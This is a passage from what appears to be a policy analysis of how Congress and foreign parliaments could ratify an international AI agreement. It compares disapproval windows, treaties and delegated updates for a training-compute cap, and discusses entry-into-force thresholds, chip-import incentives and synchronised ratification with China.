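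The U.S. Senate's *Digital Trade Promotion Act of 2025* (2025) would apply a similar design to international agreements. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it covers digital trade with trusted partners, including cooperation on AI, and requires notice before talks and a report before signature. Congress would then have 30 days to pass a resolution of disapproval. One house could extend the review by 60 days, and a further resolution could add 30, according to CongressDocket's *A bill to authorize the President to enter into digital trade agreements*. The extensions improve on the arms sales system because one chamber can obtain more time without the president's signature, but opponents might challenge them under the 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes.

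A disapproval window would suit an agreement to share test results or run an incident channel, but not a training cap, because Congress cannot create a criminal penalty or a power to inspect by failing to object. For a cap, the president would still need an ordinary bill, which members could amend or filibuster, so the window would give foreign governments very little assurance.

A treaty with conditions would best satisfy senators who think the Senate should decide on limits to military AI. Senators could demand reports, certifications and consultation before each change to the cap. But the treaty would need 67 votes in a full Senate, and there would be no deadline for a decision. The House would still have to pass the implementing law, and could make changes that weakened the cap.

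Delegated updates would solve the separate problem of keeping the agreement useful after approval. Congress could combine them with an up-or-down vote on the framework and the first limit. That combination fits a training cap better than the alternatives, provided that Congress fixes a range for the updates and reserves a vote on raising the cap. But members would have to trust an international council with limits that could put an American company out of business, and some who would accept a fixed cap would refuse.

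### When several legislatures have to vote

Even a perfect American procedure would guarantee a vote in only one country. Finke's group of signatories would contain 33 governments, and many would need their parliaments' consent. France takes more than three years on average to ratify an agreement after signing it, about twice as long as the 17-month American schedule. A small first group, which Scher and colleagues favor anyway, would need approval from fewer legislatures.

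No legislature wants to limit its own companies while rivals remain free, so each has reason to wait for the others. An entry-into-force rule can remove much of the risk of going first. An AI agreement might take effect only once countries holding 90 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, including the United States and China, had ratified it. Congress could then vote early, because the agreement's limits would bind nobody until China had also ratified it.

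A demanding rule for when an agreement takes effect lets holdouts block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries and has not taken effect 30 years after it opened for signature. A weaker rule puts pressure on latecomers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did in 1997, but exposes early members to competition from countries that stay out. For AI, the rule should probably name only the countries whose absence would defeat the agreement's purpose and let others join later.

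Access to advanced chips could encourage the remaining countries to approve the agreement. Belfield proposes that only countries with certified rules on frontier AI be allowed to import such chips. Parliaments that voted late would have a strong incentive to approve, although some members would reasonably feel that they had little choice. The import restriction would work less well on a country that could make its own chips.

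Ratification does not show that a partner is ready to comply. The 2015 act requires the president to notify Congress, at least 30 days before a trade agreement takes effect with a country, that the country has taken the necessary measures. An AI law could require a similar finding that China had registered its chips and admitted inspectors. China could reasonably ask for the same from the United States. To keep each side from waiting for the other to finish first, the agreement would need matching steps on fixed dates, with both governments completing ratification on the same day.

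Legislatures that vote early also risk having the text change afterward. Mexico's Senate approved USMCA in June 2019 and had to vote again that December, after the three governments revised it to satisfy Democrats in the US House. With 33 parties, one such revision could send the agreement back to dozens of parliaments. Governments could reduce that risk by consulting the most demanding legislatures before signature and agreeing on a period in which all of them will vote. The International Labour Organization has a related rule that normally requires governments to submit each new labor convention to their legislatures within a year, even if the governments themselves oppose it. A similar commitment in an AI agreement would prevent governments from quietly avoiding a vote while leaving every parliament free to refuse.
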